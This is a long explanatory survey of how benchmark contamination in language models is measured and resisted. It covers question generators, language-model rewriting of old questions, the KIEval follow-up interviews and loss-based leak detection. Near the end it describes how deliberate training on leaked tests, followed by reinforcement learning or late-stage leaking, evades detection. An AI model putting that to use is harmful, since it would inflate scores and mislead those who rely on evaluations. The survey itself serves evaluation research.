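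To find out whether a model has memorised the original questions, testers need new ones that are no harder. They can choose numbers with as many digits as the original values, from ranges that include those values. For the toy problem, the ICLR Blogposts analysis suggests a total between 10 and 100 and between 4 and 40 balls. With graphs, testers can keep the depth, width, operations and sentence order the same. They can also let the model use a calculator, although the test then no longer covers arithmetic. To check the difficulty, they can give both sets of questions to a model that cannot have seen the originals. If that model also does worse on the new questions, they are harder.

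BeyondBench adjusts difficulty for a different reason, to make sure the answer fits within the model's output limit. The program estimates how many tokens the solution needs and shrinks the puzzle by a fifth at a time until the whole exchange takes up no more than 85% of the limit. This is fairer to models with short limits, but it could give them smaller puzzles than other models get.

The team used random seed 42 for all the main results so that every model would get the same questions. The program and the seed are public, so anyone can reproduce the test and train a model on it. The generator protects against contamination only if testers change the seed, and they then have to rerun the older models for a fair comparison.

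### How often questions repeat

Changing the seed helps only if the generator can produce enough different questions. The collision rate of Chen and colleagues is the average share of questions that two versions of a test have in common. Suppose a template has three slots, each of which can hold any number from 10 to 99. That makes 90³, or 729,000, possible questions. If two tests each contain 1,000 different questions picked at random, the average number they share is

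1,000 × 1,000 / 729,000 ≈ 1.4

The collision rate is therefore about 0.14%. Conditions on the numbers can raise it considerably. If only one combination in ten gives a sensible problem, 72,900 questions remain and the two tests share about 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen some of the number ranges to get enough valid versions, which made the arithmetic harder.

Easy questions repeat most, because they have few parts to vary. The formula in the DyVal paper, which assumes six possible operations, gives 6 × 10 × 10 = 600 different trees for the arithmetic task at level D1 and about 28 trillion at level D4. Each DyVal test has 500 questions. If the program picked every tree independently, more than half the questions in a new D1 test would reuse a tree from the previous test, though perhaps with different names or wording.

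Srivastava and colleagues say BeyondBench has more than 10¹⁵ possible questions for every task. From this they calculate that a particular new question has less than a one in a thousand chance of appearing among a trillion training examples. But they count combinations of settings and seeds, and different seeds can produce the same question. For example, a program that asks for queens to be placed on an empty board with 4 to 12 squares per side can produce only nine puzzles. Other questions differ only on the surface. The three pegs in the Tower of Hanoi can be labeled with different letters in 15,600 ways, all with the same solution.

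A program can also make new questions by recombining the same statements. *Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge this way, using 21,525 statements from 62 university textbooks and about as many false ones written by DeepSeek-R1. For each question, a program picks eight to ten statements and asks which combination of them is correct. GPT-5.1 scored highest among more than 50 models, with 62.1%, and the ranking stayed stable over five sets of questions made with different seeds.

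The 10,606 science statements alone allow about 5 × 10³⁰ sets of nine, so no model could memorise all the questions. But a model could answer any question if it learned which of the 43,019 statements are true. Many models have probably seen some of the true statements, since these come from published textbooks. This is partly legitimate in a test of knowledge, but learning the false statements from a leaked list would not be.

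Encyclo-K's low scores also need careful interpretation. An average question is more than 3,000 tokens long and requires several correct judgments, so a model can get most of them right and still choose the wrong combination. Human reviewers checked only the form of the statements. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote a "false" statement that is actually true, the error would appear in every question that uses it.

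### Training on the generator

A developer can also train a model on a generator's output. In the toy problem, a model that learns to add up the known toys and subtract the sum from the total can solve every version. Such training prepares the model for the test even if the collision rate is close to zero.

Srivastava and colleagues measured how much this helps. They fine-tuned five models on 66,000 BeyondBench questions and tested them on questions made with a different seed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training on worked answers:

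| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.5 → 78.2 | 20.8 → 51.4 | 8.1 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 → 89.2 | 30.3 → 68.4 | 16.4 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5 → 88.4 | 37.9 → 72.1 | 22.6 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 → 76.8 | 15.5 → 42.8 | 8.0 → 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.5 → 94.2 | 63.4 → 81.4 | 52.1 → 66.8 |

Reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for each correct answer, worked almost as well. Most of the improvement came from the first 60% of the training questions.

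The gains are large enough to change how models rank. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on the easy and medium tasks than both the untrained Qwen2.5-72B (80.5% and 46.2%), a model ten times its size, and GPT-5 without tools (88.4% and 61.6%). It remained behind both on the hard tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues still see the experiment as a success. When they trained the same 7B model directly on the test questions of GSM8K and MATH, it scored 99.1% and 97.8%, far higher than the trained models scored on BeyondBench's hard tasks. They also argue that a model that learns a general method for a puzzle has acquired a real skill and should get credit for it. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can solve these puzzles, but people usually read the score as a sign of general reasoning ability. A model trained on puzzles from the generator will therefore look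 better at reasoning than it is, unless the training also helps with other tasks.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on generated questions improves its performance on other tasks. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on questions from DyVal. The model improved on DyVal questions harder than those it was trained on and on six other benchmarks, including GSM8K. Two of the six covered kinds of algorithm problem that were not in the training data. The training seems to have taught the model something useful beyond the questions it was trained on.

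Mirzadeh and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions from 50 templates with one extra clause and tested it on different templates. It did slightly better on other problems with one extra clause but worse on problems with two. Each of these studies fine-tuned only one model in this way, so it is unclear whether their results differ because of the model, the questions or the training.

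Testers can make such training less effective by keeping some templates or types of puzzle secret. A model may still benefit from practice on the public ones, but it has to apply what it has learned to problems with a different structure.

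## Old questions rewritten by a language model

Question generators are less useful in subjects such as history, law and medicine. In these subjects, researchers can instead have a language model rewrite the questions in an existing benchmark. Each new question should test the same thing as the original, or seed question, without letting a model answer from memory.

One reason to rewrite old questions is that new ones are expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts, cost more than $120,000, or about $270 a question, and that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam set aside $500,000 for theirs. Many older benchmarks also contain good questions. Researchers have years of results on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and could not compare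 new results with these if they dropped the benchmarks.

### Same meaning or new question

Some rewrites keep the meaning of the seed question, so the old answer still applies. Others produce a new question that tests similar knowledge, so the language model must also supply a new answer. The table shows how GPT-4o rewrote one school science question in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The correct answer to the original is that the Sun influences the formation of waves.

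| Type of rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans? |
| *Same meaning* | |
| Synonyms | Which statement best outlines the impact of the Sun on the oceans? |
| Translation | Quelle affirmation décrit le mieux l'effet du Soleil sur les océans ? |
| Reordered options | The same question, with the correct answer moved from A to B |
| Added context | Two sentences about dawn over the sea, then the same question |
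| *New question* | |
| Imitation | Which statement best describes the role of the Moon on ocean tides? |
| Application | How would you model the effect of sunlight on ocean currents? (shortened) |

New questions carry more risk because the language model can get the answer wrong. One MMLU question describes two actions and asks which are clearly immoral. GPT-4o turned it into a question about how contemporary ethics defines moral wrong and chose the option about breaking a universal law. A human expert chose the one about fairness and justice. Philosophers disagree about that definition, so the new question probably has no single correct answer.

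### Meta Probing Agents

Some of the researchers behind DyVal also developed Meta Probing Agents (MPA), a rewriting system described in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One language model, the probing agent, receives a seed question and an instruction to change it. A second, the judge agent, decides whether the two versions still test the same thing. If it decides they don't, the probing agent tries again. GPT-4-Turbo played both parts.

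MPA can make five changes:

1. reword the question
2. reword the answer options
3. shuffle the options, which needs only a simple program
4. add related but unnecessary context
5. add a plausible wrong option

The researchers link the first three changes to language understanding, the fourth to problem solving and the fifth to knowledge of the subject. They can apply them separately or together. Problems without answer options, such as those in GSM8K, get only the first and fourth.

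Six models all scored lower on the rewritten questions. With all five changes, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84.4% to 68.9% on MMLU and from 96.2% to 84.7% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Zhu and colleagues took the drops as a sign of contamination, but the new questions may be harder or contain mistakes. When Sun and colleagues applied the MPA changes to the question about the oceans, GPT-4o added the "wrong" option that the Sun affects the sea's salinity, which is true because evaporation leaves the salt behind.

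Thirty reviewers checked 1,800 of the original MPA questions. They judged 94% equivalent to their seed questions and found the answer still correct for 97%. But they checked the changes for each of the three abilities separately. If each set of changes independently makes 3% of the answers wrong, all three together make about 9% wrong, which could explain up to half of GPT-4-Turbo's drop on MMLU.

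As a control, the team had experts write 30 new reasoning questions, which no model could have seen. GPT-4 scored 60% on both the originals and the rewrites, so rewriting did not seem to make them harder. But 30 questions is a very small sample, and reasoning questions may be the wrong comparison, because GPT-4-Turbo lost less than one point on three public reasoning tasks after rewriting, far less than on MMLU.

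### AdEval

AdEval moves further away from the seed question. Yang (2026), in *AdEval*, uses five steps:

1. A language model lists the knowledge behind the seed question and sums up its main idea. One seed question asks which of four regular expressions, patterns for searching text, is equivalent to `(a*+b)*(c+d)`. The knowledge points include the meanings of the star and the plus sign.
2. A model with web access looks up some of these points and writes an explanation of each.
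3. A model writes new questions from this material. They can cover the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.
4. A test model answers the new questions. If it scores more than five points lower than on the originals, the system simplifies the questions it got wrong. If it scores more than five points higher, the system makes the questions it got right harder. This repeats until the scores are within five points of each other.
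5. Several models vote on the quality of each question, and the system rewrites any question that does not get a majority.

AdEval used the seed question above to make a remembering question about which symbol means "zero or more repetitions". A creating question asks for a pattern that matches any number of a's, then one or more b's, then c or d. The answer marked correct for the creating question seems to be wrong. It begins with `(a*+b+)`, where the middle plus sign means "or" in the seed question's notation. Another option begins correctly with `(a*b+)`.

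To test resistance to contamination, Yang fine-tuned three small models on seed questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The models' scores on the original questions rose by more than 20 points but hardly changed on the AdEval questions. Three models, deciding by vote, flagged 5.8% of the new MMLU-based questions as faulty, compared with 7.5% and 9.0% for two earlier methods.

AdEval's questions also matched the overall difficulty of the originals, but this was guaranteed because the system keeps adjusting the questions until the scores agree. Individual questions may still be much easier or harder than the originals.

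### A controlled test of 20 strategies

Sun and colleagues compared 20 rewriting strategies under the same conditions. They criticised earlier studies for looking only at average scores. A drop in a model's score after rewriting is hard to interpret without knowing how an uncontaminated model would have done. Even if the contaminated model's score falls back to the clean level, it may be getting different questions right than the uncontaminated model would.

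The team started with 14 open models and used three checks to exclude those that might have been trained on the tests. The first looks at the least probable tokens in each question, since a model trained on the text assigns even these a higher probability. The second checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled one. The third hides a wrong answer option and prompts the model to fill it in. Four models failed at least one check, leaving ten with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. Passing does not prove that these ten were uncontaminated, and Qwen2.5-14B only narrowly passed the order check on two benchmarks.

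The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions), and RepliQA (which asks about invented people and places). RepliQA was too new for the models to have seen it.

The researchers then contaminated every model with each benchmark in two ways. To imitate a careless leak, they trained the model once on three copies of the benchmark mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples (mild contamination). To imitate deliberate cheating, they trained it three times on the benchmark alone (intensive contamination). Scores on the original questions rose by 0.8 to 92.9 percentage points.

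GPT-4o rewrote the questions using 20 strategies. Sixteen kept the original meaning, including three that combine different changes (MPA, Clean-Eval and ITD). The other four produced new questions, and the team tested these only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. None of the strategies included follow-up questions that depend on the tested model's answers.

### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Two measures compare results question by question. Fidelity is the share of questions for which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the rewrite. Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten questions for which a model's result is the same before and after training on the originals.

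Let R(M, D) be the list of results of a clean model M on the original benchmark D, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Strategy S turns D into Dˢ, and Mᴰ is the model after contamination with D. For two lists x and y of length n, H is the share of places where they differ:

H(x, y) = (1/n) · Σ 1[xᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

Fidelity(S) = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, Dˢ))

Resistance(S) = 1 − H(R(M, Dˢ), R(Mᴰ, Dˢ))

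Suppose a benchmark has five questions:

| Test | Results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | 1 1 0 0 0 | 40% |
| Clean model, rewritten questions | 1 0 0 1 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, rewritten questions | 1 1 1 1 0 | 80% |

The clean model's results differ between the two versions on the second and fourth questions, so fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, although the versions look equally difficult because the model scores 40% on both. Contamination changes the results on the second and third rewritten questions, so resistance is also 0.6.

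A good strategy needs both high fidelity and high resistance. Leaving the questions unchanged gives a fidelity of 1 by definition, while resistance depends on how much the leak changes the results. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would probably give high resistance but low fidelity.

### What the rewrites achieved

The table gives the average results of the ten models on MMLU:

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
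|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged benchmark | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| *Same meaning* | | | |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Extra wrong options | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
| Changed sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Relevant context added | 0.899 | 0.888 | 0.861 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
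| Translation to Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Reworded options | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.863 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Reordered options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| French translation | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.863 |
| Chinese translation | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA question changes, in Chinese | 0.752 | 0.892 | 0.876 |
| MPA option changes, in Chinese | 0.697 | 0.882 | 0.865 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
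| *New question* | | | |
| Imitation | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Application | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Recall and understanding | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Small changes preserved fidelity but gave almost no protection against contamination. MPA improved resistance to intensive contamination by less than four points and reduced fidelity by 31 points. The pattern was similar on TruthfulQA, where intensive contamination did more damage. Resistance there was 0.687 for the unchanged benchmark and 0.742 for ITD, the best strategy.

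ITD and MPA were significantly more resistant than the unchanged questions on some of the five benchmarks, but no strategy was significantly more resistant on all of them. The four strategies that produce new questions were significantly more resistant on both benchmarks where the team tried them, but their fidelity was low. No strategy combined high fidelity with high resistance in the overall comparison, which left out GSM8K and RepliQA because some strategies do not apply to them.

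On RepliQA, translating the questions into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance to intensive contamination of 0.959, compared with a resistance of 0.597 for the unchanged questions. The high fidelity is not evidence of a good translation, because a model that fails almost every question in both languages will have high fidelity however bad the translation is. RepliQA's questions are about invented facts, and clean models could answer hardly any of them. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, gained 92.9 points from contamination, so it cannot have scored more than 7.1% before. Translation did stop models from using memorised answers on RepliQA, but on the other four benchmarks it gave about the same resistance as leaving the questions unchanged.

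Other experiments suggest that rewording offers little protection. In *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026), a Mistral model trained on differently worded versions of TruthfulQA test questions got 97.1% of the test questions right, while an uncontaminated version got 24.9%. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classes a leaked paraphrase or translation as direct contamination, just like an exact copy.

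Contamination may inflate scores even on new questions if they closely resemble the old ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, Qwen3-8B scored 68.9% on unseen questions from a benchmark after training on near-duplicates of other questions from it, compared with 59.0% after clean training.

### Whether fidelity is a fair demand

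Sun and colleagues treat low fidelity as a warning that a question's difficulty or subject may have changed, not as proof that the question is bad. Someone then has to check the question by hand, which removes much of the cost advantage. In one case, MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. In another, it turned a request for the products of a chemical reaction into a comparison with other reactions of the same type.

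This is a reasonable standard for rewrites that claim to ask the same question, and it is useful for comparing new scores with old ones. But perfect fidelity is not realistic. Putting an irrelevant web link in front of a question changed the result on 5–8% of the multiple-choice questions, so a fidelity of about 0.93 may be close to the practical maximum.

The demand for high fidelity is harder to defend when the new questions are different questions about the same knowledge. A student who knows why the Sun causes waves may not know how it drives ocean currents, yet both questions can belong in a good science test. If a model scored 80% on each of two unrelated tests, it would still be expected to get both questions right or both wrong in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Low fidelity shows that the new questions cannot individually replace the old ones, but not whether they measure the subject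 equally well. Expert checks of the answers and a comparison of several clean models' scores by topic would test that better.

Much of the experiment's negative conclusion depends on this point, because the strategies with the lowest fidelity had the highest resistance. Their resistance may also be overstated. Yang found that language models tend to write easy questions unless constrained, and if an uncontaminated model already gets nearly every new question right, contamination can hardly improve its score.

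Resistance also doesn't fully isolate the effect of a leak. Under mild contamination, the models trained on 20,000 ordinary examples along with the leaked data, which could change some answers without any leak, but Sun and colleagues compared them with the same models before this training. Chai and colleagues trained their clean models on ordinary examples too, which separates the effect of the leak more clearly.

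A single right or wrong mark can also be misleading if the tester samples the answers at random. A model that solves a question 70% of the time will get the same result in two attempts only 58% of the time. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, therefore sample many answers and estimate the probability of solving each question. They developed their measure for methods that suppress memorised answers, but the idea could be applied to rewritten questions as well. For each question q, Δ(q) is the difference between the treated contaminated model's probability and the clean model's. The researchers sort the questions into groups by how often the clean model solves them, average the differences within each group and then average across groups:

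SA-PPG = (1/|B|) · Σ_b (1/|D_b|) · Σ_q |Δ(q)|

Here |B| is the number of groups that contain questions, and |D_b| is the number of questions in group b. A score of 0 means the two models have the same chance on every question. Giving each group equal weight prevents the many questions that a clean model always fails from dominating the result, as they can with RepliQA.

### LastingBench

*LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) modifies tests in which a model answers questions about long texts. A model that has memorised the answer may ignore the text, so the system keeps the question and rewrites the text to support a different answer.

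The system first looks for signs of memorisation, flagging a question if the model answers correctly without the text, fails when the question is reworded, or gives the old answer after the question's meaning has been reversed. GPT-4o answered 41% of questions from HotpotQA, one of the four benchmarks, without seeing the text. A reasoning model then answers each flagged question with the text and explains its reasoning, which helps the system find the passages that contain the evidence. The system checks that these passages are enough to answer the question and writes several false versions of them, in one example replacing Dubai with Mars.

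To choose among the versions, it calculates how much each one lowers the model's perplexity on the question, a measure of how surprising the model finds it:

CPPL = PPL(q) − PPL(q | rewritten passage)

The version with the highest value is chosen. Fang and colleagues take a high value to mean that the passage strongly contradicts the model's knowledge, but it shows only that the passage makes the question easier to predict, which could just mean that the passage is relevant.

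On the rewritten HotpotQA, GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3's from about 72% to 42%. With random replacement answers, the two models scored 49% and 50%. These drops don't show how much of the original score came from contamination, because a model can learn a fact without training on the test, and it may also be less likely to rely on a text that contradicts what it has learned. The study includes no uncontaminated models for comparison and does not measure fidelity or resistance, so it does not answer the objections of Sun and colleagues.

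### Leaving the questions unchanged

Some newer methods keep the old questions and interfere with the model's memory instead, which avoids the loss of difficulty and usefulness that Al-Lawati and colleagues associate with rewording. Hou and colleagues noticed that a contaminated model keeps giving its most probable answer to questions it has memorised. Their method, RailCap, first generates that answer, then has the model answer again with some randomness. Whenever the last few tokens of the new answer match part of the first, RailCap lowers the probability of the next memorised token to that of the second most probable token. In their tests, this brought contaminated models closer to clean ones than earlier methods did.

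Chai and colleagues train a small network to make slight changes to the numbers that represent the question inside the model. These changes steer its answers towards those of a less contaminated version of the model, usually the one from before fine-tuning. The researchers report that this greatly reduces the effect of leaks with little harm to performance on clean questions.

Both methods need access to a model's internal calculations, and the second also needs an earlier version of the model. Outside testers rarely have either for commercial models, so they can usually change only the questions.

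## An interviewing model that asks follow-up questions: KIEval

Outside testers can also keep an old question and ask the model about its answer. Oral examiners do this with students who may have learned an answer by heart. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), short for "knowledge-grounded interactive evaluation", automates this with three language models. The candidate is the model under test. The interactor questions the candidate, basing each question on earlier answers, and the evaluator grades the replies.

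A candidate model trained on a leaked benchmark may have seen the answer to the seed question but not the follow-up questions, because the interactor writes those only after the candidate replies. A model that has only memorised the correct option should therefore do badly when it has to apply the idea behind the answer.

### How an interview runs

An interview has six steps:

1. The system draws a random sample of questions from an existing multiple-choice benchmark and keeps those that the evaluator can answer correctly.
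2. The candidate answers one of these seed questions.
3. The interactor receives the question, the correct answer and the candidate's answer, and writes a follow-up question.
4. The candidate replies.
5. The evaluator reads the conversation and its own earlier grades, then rates the new reply. It can also end the interview.
6. If the interview continues, the interactor asks another question, for up to five rounds in total.

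Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 as both interactor and evaluator, and took 200 seed questions from each of five benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero to make the interviews reproducible.

The first step filters out questions the evaluator gets wrong because it would be a poor judge of conversations about them. The filter probably also removes some questions whose official answer is wrong. But it removes the hardest questions too, so the test provides little information about candidates that know more than the evaluator.

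KIEval instructs the interactor to ask probing questions that challenge the candidate's assumptions, to stay neutral and not to teach. It also tells the interactor that the candidate's answer is "likely to be incorrect", and it does this for every candidate, including one that has just answered correctly. This makes the interactor less likely to agree with mistakes. But a candidate with the right answer then has to defend it, and a model that gives way easily may lose marks however much it knows.

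In an invented example, the seed question is why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer. The candidate correctly chooses the option that metal draws heat from the hand faster, which would earn full marks on a multiple-choice test. The interactor then asks what a thermometer would show on each spoon. The candidate replies that the metal one would be colder, which is wrong because both are at room temperature. The interactor next asks which spoon would feel hotter after a day in a hot car, and the candidate correctly says the metal one, because it passes heat to the hand faster. When the interactor asks how this fits with the answer about the thermometer, the candidate only repeats that metal is a colder material, and the evaluator ends the interview.

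### From ratings to a score

The evaluator rates each reply on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The facts are correct |
| Logic | The reasoning is sound and supports the conclusion |
| Relevance | The reply stays on the topic and within the role of an assistant |
| Coherence | The reply fits the conversation and the candidate's earlier statements |
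| Conciseness | The reply is short and clear, without needless repetition |

The scale runs from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong) with no middle value, so the evaluator must decide whether a reply is above or below average. The evaluator writes a short comment before each rating and also gives a separate overall rating. The evaluator can stop the interview if the candidate leaves the topic, gives an empty reply, breaks the rules, repeats itself or steps out of the assistant's role.

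The score for an interview is a weighted mean of the ratings:

KIEval score = Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−i/n)

Here sᵢ is the rating in round i and n is the number of rounds. The weights get smaller, so early replies count more. In a five-round interview they are as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Share of the score | 29% | 23% | 19% | 16% | 13% |

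The system calculates one such score for each criterion and one for the overall rating. Both the falling weights and the early stopping brought the scores closer to human ratings.

Yu and colleagues give 1.0 as the perfect score and report their results out of 100. They do not explain how they convert ratings from 1 to 4 into such a score, or how they count the rounds missed when an interview stops early. If the interview about the spoons received overall ratings of 2, 4 and 1, the weighted mean of the three rounds would be 2.4. Dividing by the top rating of 4 gives 60 out of 100, while a scale that converts a rating of 1 to zero gives 47. If the two missing rounds counted as zeros, dividing by 4 would give 43. The treatment of missing rounds could affect the contamination results in particular, because the evaluator stopped more of the contaminated models' interviews early.

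Yu and colleagues tested seven models. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 70B had similar multiple-choice accuracy (72.1% and 70.2%) but very different interview scores (92.1 and 81.1). The team concludes that multiple-choice tests can hide differences in how well models explain and use what they know. But GPT-3.5's interview score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, was 97.6, which left almost no room to tell better models apart. Much stronger models have appeared since, and harder seed questions would help only if the evaluator could answer them.

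### What a leak did to the scores

To test whether the interviews resist contamination, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They started from the base model, which had not been trained as a chatbot, and fine-tuned every version on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. The control received only this fine-tuning. For the second version, they added the ARC-Challenge test questions and answers to the fine-tuning data. For the third, they trained the model on the same test as ordinary pretraining text before fine-tuning it. Each training stage made four passes through its data.

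The table compares these three models with LLaMA 2 7B Chat, Meta's own chatbot version. The second column is the share of ARC-Challenge questions each model got right, and the others are interview scores:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | Overall | Accuracy | Logic | Relevance | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52.8 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Leak in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 52.3 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
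| Leak in pretraining | 76.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 54.5 | 49.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 57.8 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 90.1 | 80.2 | 74.0 |

The leaks raised the benchmark score by 17 and 24 points and lowered the interview score by 10 and 15. The contaminated models often went off topic or kept repeating the same false claims. Yu and colleagues infer that training on a test teaches a model to memorise answers but gives it no knowledge it can use elsewhere.

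In a second experiment, they contaminated the control model by fine-tuning it on the questions from MT-Bench with answers from GPT-4. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions with fixed follow-ups, graded by a language model. The control model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, while its ARC-Challenge accuracy stayed at about 52%. Contamination can evidently raise scores on a benchmark with fixed questions, even if the benchmark uses conversations and a language model as grader.

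The interview score also fell in this experiment, from 62.6 to 57.5, but that may not mean much because scores for the same model also varied between experiments. The control model had scored 66.3 in the first experiment, almost four points higher, and LLaMA 2 7B Chat scored 74.4 in the main comparison and 77.9 in the contamination test. Yu and colleagues do not explain these differences. The falls of 10 and 15 points are harder to dismiss, although each comes from a single training run.

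### Missing understanding or damaged conversation

The contaminated models scored lower in the interviews than the control model, which means that the training did more than teach them the answers. If they had only memorised the answers, they should have done about as well as the control model.

With both leaks, accuracy fell least, by 9 and 11 points, and conciseness fell most, by 13 and 22. Relevance fell by 12 and 19. A model can stay on topic and avoid repeating itself without understanding the topic. Training on the leaked test data may therefore have damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, perhaps because it taught them to give very short answers in a fixed form.

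The loss figures support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues also measured loss on ARC-Challenge's separate training questions, which they had not leaked, and the contaminated models predicted these questions worse than the control model did. Loss was 3.12 for the control model, 4.05 after the leak in fine-tuning and 3.88 after the leak in pretraining.

*Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) found similar damage in the same base model, LLaMA 2 7B. After the model was trained only on the practice questions of many benchmarks, its score for summarising news articles, which measures overlap with a human summary, fell from 8.67 to 0.25. A version trained only on MMLU's practice questions scored zero on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, down from 25.9 before the training. Further training on general instruction data made the first model's summaries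 almost as good as those of a model given only the instruction data, but the first model still solved fewer programming tasks, 20.7% against 28.7%. The chat training in the KIEval experiment may likewise have repaired only part of the damage.

Chat training itself also has a strong effect on the interview score. LLaMA 2 7B Chat has the same base model as the control and scored only five points higher on the benchmark, but almost 12 points higher in the interviews. The model fine-tuned on leaked data lost fewer points than that.

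A general loss of conversational skill could hide an advantage from the leak. Suppose memorised facts raised the interview score by five points and clumsier conversation lowered it by 15. The score would fall by ten points, and the test would look resistant to contamination even though the leak had helped. The experiment shows that these particular models gained nothing overall, but a contaminated model with good chat training might still gain.

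Sun and colleagues measure a test's resistance to contamination question by question, and a fall in score counts against the test just as a rise does. Yu and colleagues compared only average scores, so their results don't show how many individual interviews changed.

### Detecting a leak after fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues used the same models to test two ways of detecting contamination from a model's loss. The simpler one compares the average loss on the test questions with the average loss on similar questions that did not leak. The other, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens in each text, because a model trained on the text should give even these a higher probability. They measured the success of Min-K% by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random leaked question above a random unleaked one (0.5 for guessing).

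Both methods detected the leak in pretraining. The loss on the test questions was 1.86 lower than on the comparison questions, and Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.89. After the leak in fine-tuning, the two losses differed by only 0.09 and the AUC was 0.54, about the same as for the control model. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning trains a model only on the answer, which is very short in a multiple-choice test. The model can learn the right option without learning to predict the question.

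The figure of 0.89 also overstates how well such methods would detect most accidental leaks, which involve much less exposure than four passes over about 1,200 questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that these methods barely beat guessing when tested on models trained about once on a huge text collection. Many better results came from comparing older texts with newer ones, which a program can tell apart without using the model. The KIEval experiment avoids this problem, since Min-K% could not separate the two sets of questions with the control model.

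Loss-based detection can work after fine-tuning if the leaked answers are longer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked half the questions of six mathematics and science benchmarks to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, together with worked answers from a stronger model. They measured the probability the model assigned to its own answers to the leaked and unseen questions. Three simple methods, including Min-K%, reached an average AUC of about 0.73.

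Continued training with reinforcement learning on clean questions removed most of this signal. The AUC of the simplest method, which uses the average loss, fell from 0.75 to 0.61 and approached 0.5 with more training. After the same reinforcement learning, the contaminated model still averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, against 40.5% for a model without the leak.

Wang and colleagues trace the disappearing signal to clipping, a safeguard in many reinforcement learning methods that ignores updates that would change a token's probability too much. The detection methods depend on a gap in the loss on correct answers:

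G = average loss on unseen questions − average loss on leaked questions

Reinforcement learning makes the model more confident in its correct answers. The loss can fall further on unseen questions because the model started out less confident there. Some of its correct answers to these questions are also flukes to which it assigned low probability. Clipping reduces their influence, so training relies more on typical answers. The loss on unseen questions then falls faster and G shrinks. When the team switched clipping off, the AUC of the simplest method fell by only 0.02 instead of 0.14, which supports this explanation.

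A developer can avoid detection even without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also took models that could already reason well and leaked tests to them in the last step of training. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but almost all the detection methods did no better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so the methods could hardly distinguish them from the leaked ones.

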